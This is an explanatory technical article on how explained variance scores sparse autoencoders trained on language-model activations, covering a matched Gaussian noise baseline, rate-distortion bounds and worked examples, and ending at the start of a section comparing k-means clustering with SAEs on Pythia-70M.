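# Explained variance in sparse autoencoders and the matched Gaussian baseline

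## What explained variance measures in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break them into parts a person can inspect. Explained variance (EV) is the usual score for how well the SAE reconstructs its input. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. The matched Gaussian baseline is a proposed check on that score that compares the EV on real activations with the EV on random vectors with the same mean and covariance but no other structure.

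A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are not very informative, since each tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) summarises a possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that the model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space, and that the concepts interfere little because only a few are active on any one input. If this is right, it should be possible to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn that list.

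High EV can then look like confirmation of sparse structure. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, has written that he initially considered it "pretty solid evidence" of such structure, before he began testing whether cruder methods could do as well. Whether high EV is evidence of sparse structure depends on what the score measures.

### From activation to latents and back

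An SAE has a single hidden layer, whose units go by the name of latents. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned constant vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The vector z holds one number per latent. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of W), which detects something in the activation, and a decoder direction (a column of D), which the SAE adds back in proportion to the latent's value. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. It is normally much larger than the number of dimensions: Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, went up to 16 million for GPT-4.

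The two equations don't make z sparse, so training has to enforce sparsity. The older method adds an L1 penalty and minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that the latents come out too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent of value f that has to reconstruct the number 1, with λ = 1. Minimising (1 − f)² + f gives f = 1/2, so the SAE outputs 1/2 even though f = 1 would reconstruct the number exactly. The TopK method avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input. The average number of active latents per input is called L0, and it equals k for a TopK SAE.

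In a toy example, the activation is x = (2, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both b and c are zero, and each encoder direction equals its decoder direction. The encoder takes three dot products and gets 2, 4 and 4.4. With k = 1, it keeps only the 4.4, and the decoder returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The squared error is 0.64, while the squared length of x is 20. Keeping a second latent would add 4 × (0, 1), giving (2.64, 7.52) and raising the squared error to 12.8, because the two directions overlap and the sum counts the shared part twice. Training has to adjust the encoder so that latents that fire together do not double-count this overlap.

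### The statistics behind the score

The mean μ of a set of activations is their average, entry by entry. The variance of one entry is its average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of two entries is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when the entries tend to rise together. The covariance matrix contains these numbers, with the variances on its diagonal. The sum of the diagonal is the total variance, V = E‖x − μ‖², where E is the average over activations.

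Principal components are perpendicular axes chosen according to how the activations vary. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Suppose an activation has two entries, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 4. PC1 is then the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 9, and the other component is (1, −1), with variance 1. The total variance is 10 on either set of axes. A reconstruction that keeps the position along PC1 and uses the mean for the position along the other component has an average squared error of 1, so it explains nine tenths of the variance.

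The multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve extended to vectors. To sample from it, one multiplies each principal component by an independent standard normal number and by the square root of that component's variance, then adds the results to the mean. The mean and covariance therefore determine a Gaussian completely, but distributions that aren't Gaussian can share them. For example, a handful of tight clusters can have the same mean and covariance as a smooth Gaussian cloud.

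### The formula and its fixed points

Explained variance is

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

The fraction subtracted from 1 is called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalised mean squared error, which divides the autoencoder's error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. An FVU or normalised error of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to an EV of 0.8. However, Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to unit length first, so their figures describe the rescaled vectors and may not match the EV of the raw ones.

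Dividing by the variance makes EV independent of the activations' scale. If every activation vector were ten times as long, the squared error of an equally good reconstruction would be a hundred times as large, but EV would stay the same. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as its reason for using EV as the primary measure of reconstruction.

Expanding the squared error around the mean puts the formula in a more revealing form:

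EV = (2 E⟨x − μ, x̂ − μ⟩ − E‖x̂ − μ‖²) / V

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The first term measures how much the reconstruction agrees with the activation, and the second measures the size of the reconstruction's deviations from the mean. For a perfect copy, both averages equal V, so EV = (2V − V)/V = 1. If the SAE always outputs the mean, both averages are zero and EV = 0. If x̂ is an independent draw from the same distribution as x, the dot product averages to zero and the size term equals V, so EV = −1. This reconstruction matches the mean, covariance and every other statistic of the activations' distribution, but it scores worse than always outputting the mean because it is unrelated to the activation it is meant to reconstruct.

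The score has no lower bound, and it falls below 0 whenever the size term is more than twice the agreement. If the SAE gets every direction right but multiplies each deviation from the mean by a factor a, then EV = 1 − (1 − a)², which is 0.75 for a = 1/2, 0 for a = 2 and −3 for a = 3. An SAE should not score below 0 on the activations it trained on, since it could score 0 by switching off all latents and setting b to the mean, but there is no such guarantee for vectors from another source.

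### Five scores for one reconstruction

Researchers compute explained variance in different ways. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the ratio of averages above. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replace the squared error with the variance of the residual x − x̂, summed over dimensions before dividing. Variance ignores any constant offset, so an SAE whose output is always wrong by the same vector gets a perfect score under this version. *SPARK 9005*, a ticket about regression scores in the data-processing library Apache Spark, describes the same discrepancy and notes that the two versions agree only when the predictor is unbiased.

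A larger change is to compute a ratio for each activation and then average the ratios. Heimersheim found this version in SAEBench and in SAELens, a software library for SAEs, and could not think of a natural quantity it corresponds to. It gives extra weight to activations near the mean, because their denominators are small. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) likewise describes its R² score as the proportion captured on each instance. One can also score each dimension separately and average the scores, or divide by E‖x‖² without subtracting the mean.

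An example with four activations is enough to distinguish all five. The activations are (10, 1), (2, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1), and their mean is (6, 0). Their squared distances from the mean are 17, 17, 1 and 1, so V = 9. Suppose the SAE always reconstructs the first entry exactly and outputs 1 for the second. The squared errors are then 0, 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
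|---|---|---|
| Mean not subtracted | 1 − 2/45 | 0.956 |
| Variance of the residual, pooled over dimensions | 1 − 1/9 | 0.889 |
| Ratio of averages | 1 − 2/9 | 0.778 |
| Average over dimensions | (1 − 1)/2 | 0.000 |
| Average of ratios over activations | 1 − (0 + 4/17 + 0 + 4)/4 | −0.059 |

The same reconstruction can score close to 1 or below zero, depending on which version of explained variance is used. The name best fits the ratio of averages with the mean subtracted. If the mean is not subtracted, a constant guess of (6, 0) scores 0.8 on these four points, so zero no longer marks the score of a constant guess at the mean. With the average of ratios, a single activation close to the mean can dominate the score.

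The gaps are usually smaller in real data than in this example, but they don't vanish. As part of correcting a comparison between SAEs and clustering, Heimersheim began subtracting the mean in his calculation. This lowered the explained variance of one set of reconstructions from 0.8887 to 0.8568 at one layer of a small model, and that of another set from 0.8044 to 0.7197 at the next layer. He also found that the ratio of averages and the average of ratios give roughly proportional FVUs within a layer, but the factor changes from layer to layer. Ranking several SAEs at one layer is therefore fairly safe with either version, as long as it is used for all of them, but comparing numbers from different papers is not safe unless both papers state their formula.

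### Why the score needs L0 and dictionary size

EV does not measure sparsity, and an SAE can easily reach an EV of 1 without learning anything. For example, its dictionary could simply copy the network's own coordinates, with one latent for each coordinate axis and one for its negative. For Gemma 2 2B, that makes 4,608 latents, far fewer than the 65,000 of a typical large SAE. Each positive entry of an activation turns on the latent for its axis, each negative entry turns on the latent for the negative of its axis, and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. However, L0 can then be as high as 2,304.

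An SAE with a large enough dictionary can also reach high explained variance without finding any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct perfectly by spreading its latents densely over all directions, because some decoder direction then matches any given activation and the latent's value supplies the length. They call such a solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Enlarging a finite dictionary also loosens the bottleneck, since choosing 32 latents out of a million can carry much more information than choosing 32 out of a thousand. They therefore consider it unfair to compare squared error across dictionary sizes.

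An informative report of EV therefore gives a curve over L0 at a fixed dictionary size. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, plot FVU against L0 for dictionaries of 65,536 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 alongside directly comparable baselines. Differences in EV can be small enough that mixing two definitions of it could easily hide them. In one check by Balagansky and colleagues at L0 = 64, replacing TopK with a fixed activation threshold after training lowered a TopK SAE's EV from 0.8577 to 0.8511.

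Even a full curve does not show which directions the explained variance lies in. EV can be high simply because a few directions dominate the total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes an SAE that explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1. Variance is also not the same as information, so the aircraft study's EV of 0.9978 on held-out images does not establish its claim that the SAE preserves most of the information in the activations.

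### Reconstruction and the model's loss

A separate test asks what happens to the language model when the SAE's output takes the place of the real activation. One runs the model, splices in x̂ at the chosen layer, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures the cross-entropy loss, that is, how badly the model now predicts the next token. The common summary is loss recovered,

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

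where H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. It resembles EV in form, with 1 for a perfect result and 0 for a baseline, but the baseline is far weaker. Zeroing a layer's activation can wreck a model. If the intact loss is 2, the zeroed loss 12 and the spliced loss 3, the SAE has recovered 90%, and yet a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% on this measure. They preferred to express the damage in training compute, and by that standard GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

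The two tests can disagree because they weight errors differently. EV counts errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. But an error in a direction the later layers don't use is harmless, while an equally long one in a direction they do use may change the prediction entirely. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and the increase in loss when they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. The relation also depends on the type of SAE, since their TopK models increased the loss less than the alternatives did at the same squared error.

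*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which EV and loss rank SAEs differently. Much of the activation at a later layer is linearly predictable from an earlier one. The method fits that prediction, trains the later SAE only on what it misses, and adds the predicted part back when reconstructing. On Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, ordinary SAEs had the higher EV at every sparsity, 0.823 to 0.902 against 0.780 to 0.864. But when the reconstructions replaced four layers at once, with each SAE reading the clean activation, the modified SAEs gave the lower loss at every sparsity. At k = 320 their loss was 2.398, against 2.260 for the intact model. In the more realistic setting, where each SAE reads activations already altered by the earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest k, and the modified ones overtook them only at k = 160 and 320.

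### EV in benchmarks and recent papers

Most current work treats EV as one measure among several. The post that launched *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) lists EV with squared error and cosine similarity as a test of how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and lists tests of the model's outputs separately. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses it as one of five SAEBench metrics, along with the loss score and three tests of the latents. *Aligned Training* reports it with recovered cross-entropy at matched L0.

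Explained variance is worth keeping for a practical reason. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed SAEs through training and found that squared error separated them more cleanly and steadily than any other metric. In a harder comparison of four close variants, each trained from three random seeds, only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. But Chanin also observes that precision is easy to achieve, since even an arbitrary function of the latents would pass such tests if it was repeatable.

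EV is precise, but it doesn't measure the quality of the latents. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must work on their own, did best on five of eight metrics in the usual L0 range despite worse reconstruction. The paper therefore calls the curve of reconstruction against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". The other metrics may themselves be unreliable. Chanin's audit gives some support for this doubt, since two of them got worse as training went on.

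Synthetic data avoid this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the true directions and can check whether the SAE found them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses such data and reports the same pattern. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best despite poor EV. SAEs built on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the highest EV but matched the true directions poorly.

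## Why compare with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance

Synthetic data can also be built to contain no directions worth finding. If an SAE can reach an EV of 0.9 on such data, an EV of 0.9 on a model's activations is weak evidence that the model represents concepts sparsely. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and almost any compression method can exploit this, whatever the directions mean, so noise that lacks this property gives too low a baseline. The matched Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the activations but no further structure, in the sense that it has the greatest entropy of any distribution with that covariance.

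### Drawing the samples

To generate the matched Gaussian noise, one computes the mean m and covariance matrix S of the activations, which have n entries each, and finds a matrix L such that LLᵀ = S. The Cholesky factorisation gives such an L, with zeros above the diagonal. Each sample is m + Lg, where g is a new vector of n independent standard normal numbers. The samples have mean m and covariance L E[ggᵀ] Lᵀ = LLᵀ = S.

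For two entries, each with variance 5, and covariance 4 between them, L has rows (2.236, 0) and (1.789, 1.342). The draw g = (1, −1) then becomes (2.236, 0.447) before the mean is added. The two independent numbers in g have opposite signs, but the resulting entries have the same sign, as positively correlated entries usually do.

Estimating the covariance accurately requires N to be much larger than n. If N is smaller than n, S has zero variance in some directions, and every Gaussian sample lies in a subspace that the real activations are not confined to. Even with N well above n, the estimate exaggerates the differences in variance between directions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and N = 4n, the principal components of the sample have variances from about 0.25 to 2.25. At N = 100n, the range narrows to about 0.81 to 1.21. Unequal variances make the noise easier to compress,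 so a sample that is too small raises the baseline. Gemma 2 2B activations have 2,304 entries, so N = 100n means about 230,000 tokens, and somewhat more in practice because tokens from the same text are not independent.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, met the same problem when using a Gaussian of this kind to control false discoveries in selecting task-relevant latents. The SAE had 32,768 latents and the data set only 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active latents and added 0.002 to each diagonal entry of their covariance matrix for numerical stability. Activations have far fewer dimensions than an SAE has latents, so the EV baseline rarely needs to drop so many dimensions.

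### Two ways to use the samples

There are two tests that one can run with a matched Gaussian, and they answer different questions.

- **Test A** takes an SAE already trained on activations and runs it on the Gaussian samples.
- **Test B** trains a new SAE on Gaussian samples, with the same dictionary size and L0, and scores it on fresh samples from the same Gaussian.

Test A measures how much a trained SAE's score depends on properties of the activations other than their mean and covariance. If the SAE scores equally well on the Gaussian, its EV is not evidence that its latents match any further structure in the activations. A lower score on the Gaussian is harder to interpret, because the SAE wasn't trained on Gaussian inputs. Without a TopK rule, the number of active latents can also differ between the two data sets, so L0 has to be reported with both scores.

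Test B measures how much EV an SAE with a given dictionary size and L0 can obtain from the covariance alone. It is a fairer comparison because a separate dictionary is trained on the Gaussian noise. If real activations still score higher, they are easier to compress than their covariance implies, at least for an SAE of that size trained with that procedure. The test requires a second training run for every setting.

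Tests A and B can give quite different results. Suppose that every activation has two entries and lies at (±√2, 0) or (0, ±√2), with equal probability. Each entry has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0, so the matched Gaussian is circularly symmetric. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and eight latents can reconstruct every activation exactly using only four latents, one for each half of each axis. Suppose the other four never fire. In test A, this SAE keeps the entry of each Gaussian sample with the larger absolute value and loses the other, which gives an EV of 1/2 + 1/π, or 0.818. In test B, the new SAE can space its eight directions evenly around the circle and reach 0.950. The gap between the original activations and the Gaussian is therefore 0.182 in test A but only 0.05 in test B, so most of the gap in test A comes from the old dictionary having no directions between the axes.

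### Why an affine map leaves no gap in test A

Any reconstruction that is an affine map, meaning it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, has exactly the same EV on real activations and on the matched Gaussian. Principal component analysis (PCA) is one example. It keeps the position along the top few components and uses the mean for the rest.

To prove this, let x have mean μ and covariance Σ, and let x̂ = Ax + b for any matrix A and vector b. With I for the identity matrix, the error is

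x − x̂ = (I − A)(x − μ) + (I − A)μ − b

The first term averages to zero and the rest is constant, so the cross term disappears when one squares and averages:

E‖x − x̂‖² = tr((I − A)Σ(I − A)ᵀ) + ‖(I − A)μ − b‖²

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The right-hand side depends on the distribution of x only through μ and Σ, so it is the same for both data sets. The total variance V is tr(Σ), which is also the same for both, so EV is too.

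As long as the same latents stay active, an SAE's reconstruction is an affine function of the activation. The only nonlinearity comes from changes in which latents are active from input to input. A gap in test A therefore requires both that the set of active latents varies and that the activations have structure that their mean and covariance do not capture. In the two-axis example, the SAE switches between axes, which is always right for the real data but often causes substantial reconstruction error for the Gaussian.

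If an SAE explains the same fraction of variance in the activations as in the matched Gaussian noise, the activations may still have structure beyond their mean and covariance. For example, an SAE that copies the network's coordinates has an explained variance of 1 on any data, so it shows no gap however much structure the activations have.

The identity is exact only if the mean and covariance come from the same activations as the real score. It also requires EV to be a ratio of averages. If EV is instead an average of per-activation ratios, it depends on how the activations spread around their mean, and even PCA can show a gap. Preprocessing also needs care, because when activations are scaled to unit length, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, the matched Gaussian samples will not all have unit length.

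### Why the Gaussian is the hardest source

The case for test B draws on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Its central quantity is the rate R(D), the smallest number of bits per entry that suffices to describe a source with mean squared error D. For independent Gaussian entries with variance σ²,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

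so each extra bit per entry divides the error by four. Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, recalls the classical result that, of all sources with a given variance, the Gaussian needs the most bits.

The result extends to vectors with any given covariance, and the proof uses the affine identity. The ideal scheme for a Gaussian amounts to an affine map plus independent Gaussian noise, y = Ax + b + noise. This scheme gives the same average squared error on any other source with the same mean and covariance. The number of bits it uses is the entropy of y minus the entropy of the noise. The covariance of y is the same for both sources, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so encoding the other source takes no more bits than encoding the Gaussian.

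A sparse source can need far fewer bits than a Gaussian with the same variance. Chang studies entries that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise standard normal. For p = 0.05 and a target EV of 0.99, the Gaussian needs ½ log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits per entry. The sparse source can be encoded by listing which entries are nonzero, which takes 0.29 bits per entry, and then using 3.32 bits for each nonzero entry, which adds an average of 0.17 bits per entry. The total is 0.45 bits per entry, at which the Gaussian would only reach an EV of 0.47. Chang's main theorem implies that this scheme is close to optimal when nonzero entries are rare and the error is small.

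This is a reason to expect that activations with sparse structure will beat their matched Gaussian in test B, but not a guarantee, because an SAE differs from an ideal compressor in two ways.

Rate-distortion theory counts bits, whereas L0 counts active latents, each of which holds a real number that can in principle carry any amount of information. The encoders also differ. Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, analyse codes that resemble an SAE's decoder, with each reconstruction a sum of a few columns of a large random matrix. They prove that a code built for a Gaussian with a given variance and error compresses any ergodic source (one whose long-run averages settle down) of no greater variance to the same error. But their encoder finds the closest of all the possible sums, whereas an SAE encoder makes a single pass without searching.

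A method between these extremes can work well. Ferdowsi, Voloshynovskiy and Kostadinov (2015), in *Sparse Multi-Layer Image Approximation*, came close to the theoretical limit on 512-dimensional Gaussian noise by fitting one codeword at a time to the remaining error, choosing from 4,096 in each of 200 rounds. A standard SAE encoder does not use the remaining error. If this makes it encode real activations poorly, for example when two similar directions fire together, their EV could fall below that of the matched Gaussian, even though the real activations are easier to compress in principle.

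### A ceiling for k latents out of M

A theorem from signal processing removes the mismatch between bits and latents. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, consider isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every direction, and approximate each sample by the best combination of k vectors from a dictionary of M. Writing C(M, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of M, their bound for n dimensions is

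FVU ≥ (1 − k/n) · (k/n)^(k/(n−k)) · C(M, k)^(−2/(n−k))

The bound holds for every dictionary, however well chosen.

The proof turns sparse approximation into a compression scheme. Naming the chosen k vectors takes at most log₂ C(M, k) bits, and further bits encode a rounded position within the subspace they span. The total error is the sum of the approximation error and the rounding error, because the two are at right angles. Rate-distortion theory gives a lower limit on the total error for that many bits and an upper limit on the rounding error. Subtracting the rounding limit from the total limit gives a lower limit on the approximation error, and choosing the number of rounding bits well gives the formula.

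*Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) states the bound in the limit of large n, but Fletcher and colleagues point out that their version holds for any n. The bound applies directly to TopK SAEs, whose encoders can do no better than the best combination. It is only a guide for SAEs whose number of active latents varies.

The table gives the resulting EV ceilings for three settings. The first two have eight latents per dimension and use the widths of two models studied in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026): a toy transformer with 64 dimensions and Pythia-70m with 512. The third corresponds to a vision-model experiment discussed below. For comparison, the fourth column gives the EV of a reconstruction that keeps the same k directions for every input.

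| n | M | k | EV with k fixed directions | Ceiling with k chosen from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 16 | 0.250 | 0.973 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.063 | 0.639 |
| 768 | 6,144 | 223 | 0.290 | 0.987 |

The first row has about 2^99 possible subsets, so the choice of subset alone conveys about 1.6 bits per dimension. The second row has 2^266 subsets, but with 512 dimensions that is only about half a bit per dimension. Doubling M lowers the minimum FVU by about 37% in the first row, where k is a quarter of n, but by only about 9% in the second, where k is a sixteenth of n.

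Now suppose the activations are sparse, so that each one is a combination of k of the M directions with random coefficients. If the directions spread evenly enough over the space, the covariance is the same as for isotropic noise, but an SAE with the right dictionary and an adequate encoder would reach an EV of 1. That is at least 0.027 above the Gaussian baseline in the 64-dimensional setting, a margin that an imperfect encoder could easily lose, and at least 0.36 above it in the 512-dimensional setting. EV can therefore distinguish sparse structure from noise far better when k is small relative to n.

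An actual SAE may fall well short of these ceilings. Jeong and Kim prove that suitable dictionaries attain the bound when M grows exponentially with n, and simulations by Fletcher and colleagues, mostly in four to ten dimensions, come close to it. Neither result covers a dictionary with eight latents per dimension in a space of hundreds of dimensions. The ceilings also apply only when variance is equal in all directions, and unequal variances can raise them a great deal. Suppose one direction out of 512 holds 90% of the variance and the rest is isotropic. An SAE could use two latents for that direction, one for each sign, and the remaining 31 active latents for the other 511. Since the ceiling for the remainder is about 0.63, the total EV could be as high as 0.96.

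Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, reports a comparison that runs test A in reverse, with SAEs that train on Gaussian samples and then reconstruct real activations. Li trained SAEs with 6,144 latents on layer 11 of SigLIP, an image encoder, and five more on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as that layer's activations. The Gaussian-trained SAEs served as controls in a study of individual latents, but the paper also gives the fraction of the layer's variance that each kind of SAE left unexplained (FVU). This was 0.096 for the SAEs trained on real activations and 0.106 for those trained on Gaussian vectors, which correspond to EVs of 0.904 and 0.894. The difference is small but real, since neither FVU varied with the SAE seed to three decimals. SAEs trained with no information about the layer except its covariance therefore reconstructed its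 activations almost as well as SAEs trained on real activations. Both scores are for real activations, so we can't tell from them whether the activations are easier to compress than the matched Gaussian.

The table's third row makes the small difference less surprising. The SAEs trained on real activations had an average of 223 active latents, and with that many, an EV of 0.987 is possible in principle even on isotropic noise, so a high EV does not require a dictionary that fits the data closely. Li's training recipe also fixes the weight of the sparsity penalty and lets L0 vary, so the comparison does not hold L0 equal. A full test B would score the Gaussian-trained SAEs on fresh Gaussian samples, use TopK to keep L0 equal, and repeat the comparison at much smaller k.

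### Weaker baselines and surrogate data

Isotropic noise is a simpler baseline, but it is far too weak, because no data is harder to approximate with k directions out of M. The best dictionary for isotropic noise leaves some fraction f of the variance unexplained. If that dictionary is rotated at random, its expected error on any fixed activation is a fraction f of the activation's squared distance from the mean, because a random rotation makes all directions equivalent. The same holds for the average over any set of activations, so at least one rotation leaves a fraction f or less unexplained. With an ideal encoder, the best dictionary for any data set therefore achieves at least as high an EV as the best dictionary for isotropic noise. A higher EV on activations than on isotropic noise is to be expected whether or not the activations have any sparse structure.

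Another option is to shuffle each entry separately across the inputs. This preserves the distribution of every entry but destroys the correlations between entries. In the example with two variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, a reconstruction that keeps only the position along the diagonal has an EV of 0.9 on the original data and 0.5 after shuffling. Because this reconstruction is affine, the drop is due entirely to the lost covariance. The result also depends on the choice of axes, since rotating the activations before shuffling would give different data. Shuffling is still useful alongside the matched Gaussian because it keeps extreme values in single entries, which the Gaussian removes.

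Random data can be a poor substitute for activations in other ways too. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method for separating the components of SAE error. The method worked as expected on fairly realistic synthetic vectors, but it failed on sums of roughly 100 random directions out of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, where a plot that should have been a straight line became a parabola. Those vectors were sparse by construction, so sparsity alone did not make them realistic.

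The matched Gaussian resembles the surrogate data that researchers have used since the early 1990s to test whether a time series is more than linearly filtered noise. The usual method takes the Fourier transform of the signal, keeps the strength of each frequency, randomises the phases and transforms back. This preserves the signal's correlations over time but removes any other structure. Researchers then compute a statistic, such as the error of a nonlinear forecast, on the signal and on many surrogates. With 19 surrogates, a signal that is only linearly filtered noise has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest error.

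Analysts learned to interpret such a result carefully. It rejects only the hypothesis of a stationary linear Gaussian process, which a signal can violate for uninteresting reasons, such as a sensor with a nonlinear response or a change in conditions halfway through a recording. One remedy was to construct surrogates that match the distribution of values as well as the correlations. The same caution applies to SAEs. Nobody supposes that activations are exactly Gaussian, so the size and cause of the gap matter more than its existence.

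### What can beat the Gaussian without being a feature

Heavy tails can cause a gap even when no feature switches on and off. An example is data with two independent entries, each with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Neither entry is ever exactly zero, but a TopK SAE with k = 1 and one latent for each half-axis has an EV of 0.875 on these data and 0.818 on the matched Gaussian. Large differences in the overall size of activations, if independent of direction, don't change the EV of a TopK SAE with no encoder biases and with b at the mean, because the reconstruction scales with the activation's deviation from the mean and the relative error stays the same.

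Clusters can have a larger effect. If the activations form three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the mean, three latents with k = 1 reconstruct them almost perfectly, while the best three directions for the matched Gaussian give an EV of 0.707. The SAE has found the three clusters, which are real structure, but this is not evidence that each activation is a sum of several concepts.

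A few outlier tokens can produce a large gap in test A but not in test B. Suppose that along one direction 999 tokens in 1,000 have the value 0 and the remaining one has the value 1,000. One latent can reconstruct all of them. The matched Gaussian has the same variance in this direction, but nearly half of its samples are negative. The SAE has no latent for negative values, so its EV in this direction falls to about 0.5. In test B the new SAE would learn a second latent for the negative side, and the gap would vanish. Language models have such outliers, called massive activations, and Delisle and Tan find that they can put up to 99.9% of the variance along PC1.

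Outliers and clusters in the real data can also produce a gap, so both need to be checked before one attributes it to sparse features. To check for outliers, one can remove the extreme tokens from the real data, re-estimate the mean and covariance, and repeat the comparison. To check for clusters, one can test whether a single latent per input already accounts for most of the gap.

### Why a ratio of errors is more informative

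In either test, subtracting the Gaussian's EV from the real one can give the same difference for very different relative reductions in error. If an SAE scores 0.59 on activations and 0.50 on the Gaussian, its error is 18% lower on the activations. With scores of 0.99 and 0.90, the difference is again 0.09, but the error is 90% lower.

The ratio of the two FVUs shows this, at 0.82 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Both data sets have the same total variance V because their covariances match, so V cancels and the ratio is the mean squared error on activations divided by that on the Gaussian.

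Because V cancels, the ratio is also robust to a dominant direction that is easy to reconstruct. Suppose V is 10 and the errors are 2 on activations and 4 on the Gaussian, which gives EVs of 0.8 and 0.6. If we add a direction with variance 990 that both reconstructions capture perfectly, the EVs become 0.998 and 0.996. Their difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002, but the ratio stays at 0.5. If PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, as in the most extreme models of Delisle and Tan, then two SAEs that both capture PC1 perfectly can differ in EV by at most 0.001, however much they differ in other directions.

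The ratio can also be converted into bits using rate-distortion theory. With an ideal code, each extra bit per dimension divides a Gaussian's error by four, provided the error is small in every direction. A ratio r therefore corresponds to a saving of ½ log₂(1/r) bits per dimension. For example, if the FVU is 0.05 on activations and 0.10 on the Gaussian, the ratio is 0.5 and the saving is half a bit per dimension, or 256 bits for an activation with 512 dimensions. This conversion is only rough because an SAE is not an ideal code.

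## Clustering against sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M

In early 2025, Heimersheim tested whether high EV implies sparse features by giving the same compression task to clustering, which never adds features together. The SAEs he looked at compress 512 dimensions into roughly 100 active latents, which he thought needed explaining. Activations may be sums of a few features, or they may fall into clusters that SAEs exploit. If the second explanation is right, an ordinary clustering algorithm should reconstruct activations about as well as SAEs do.

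### K-means as a dictionary with one active latent

He used k-means, which starts from a chosen number of points called centroids. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the centroids barely move. The reconstruction of an activation is its nearest centroid.

This is close to an SAE with L0 = 1. The squared distance from an activation x to a centroid c is

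‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, c⟩ + ‖c‖²

The first term is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of ⟨x, c⟩ − ‖c‖²/2. This is a dot product plus a constant, which is what an SAE encoder computes for each latent. K-means sets the latent with the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, and uses each latent's centroid as its decoder direction. The number of centroids is the dictionary size.

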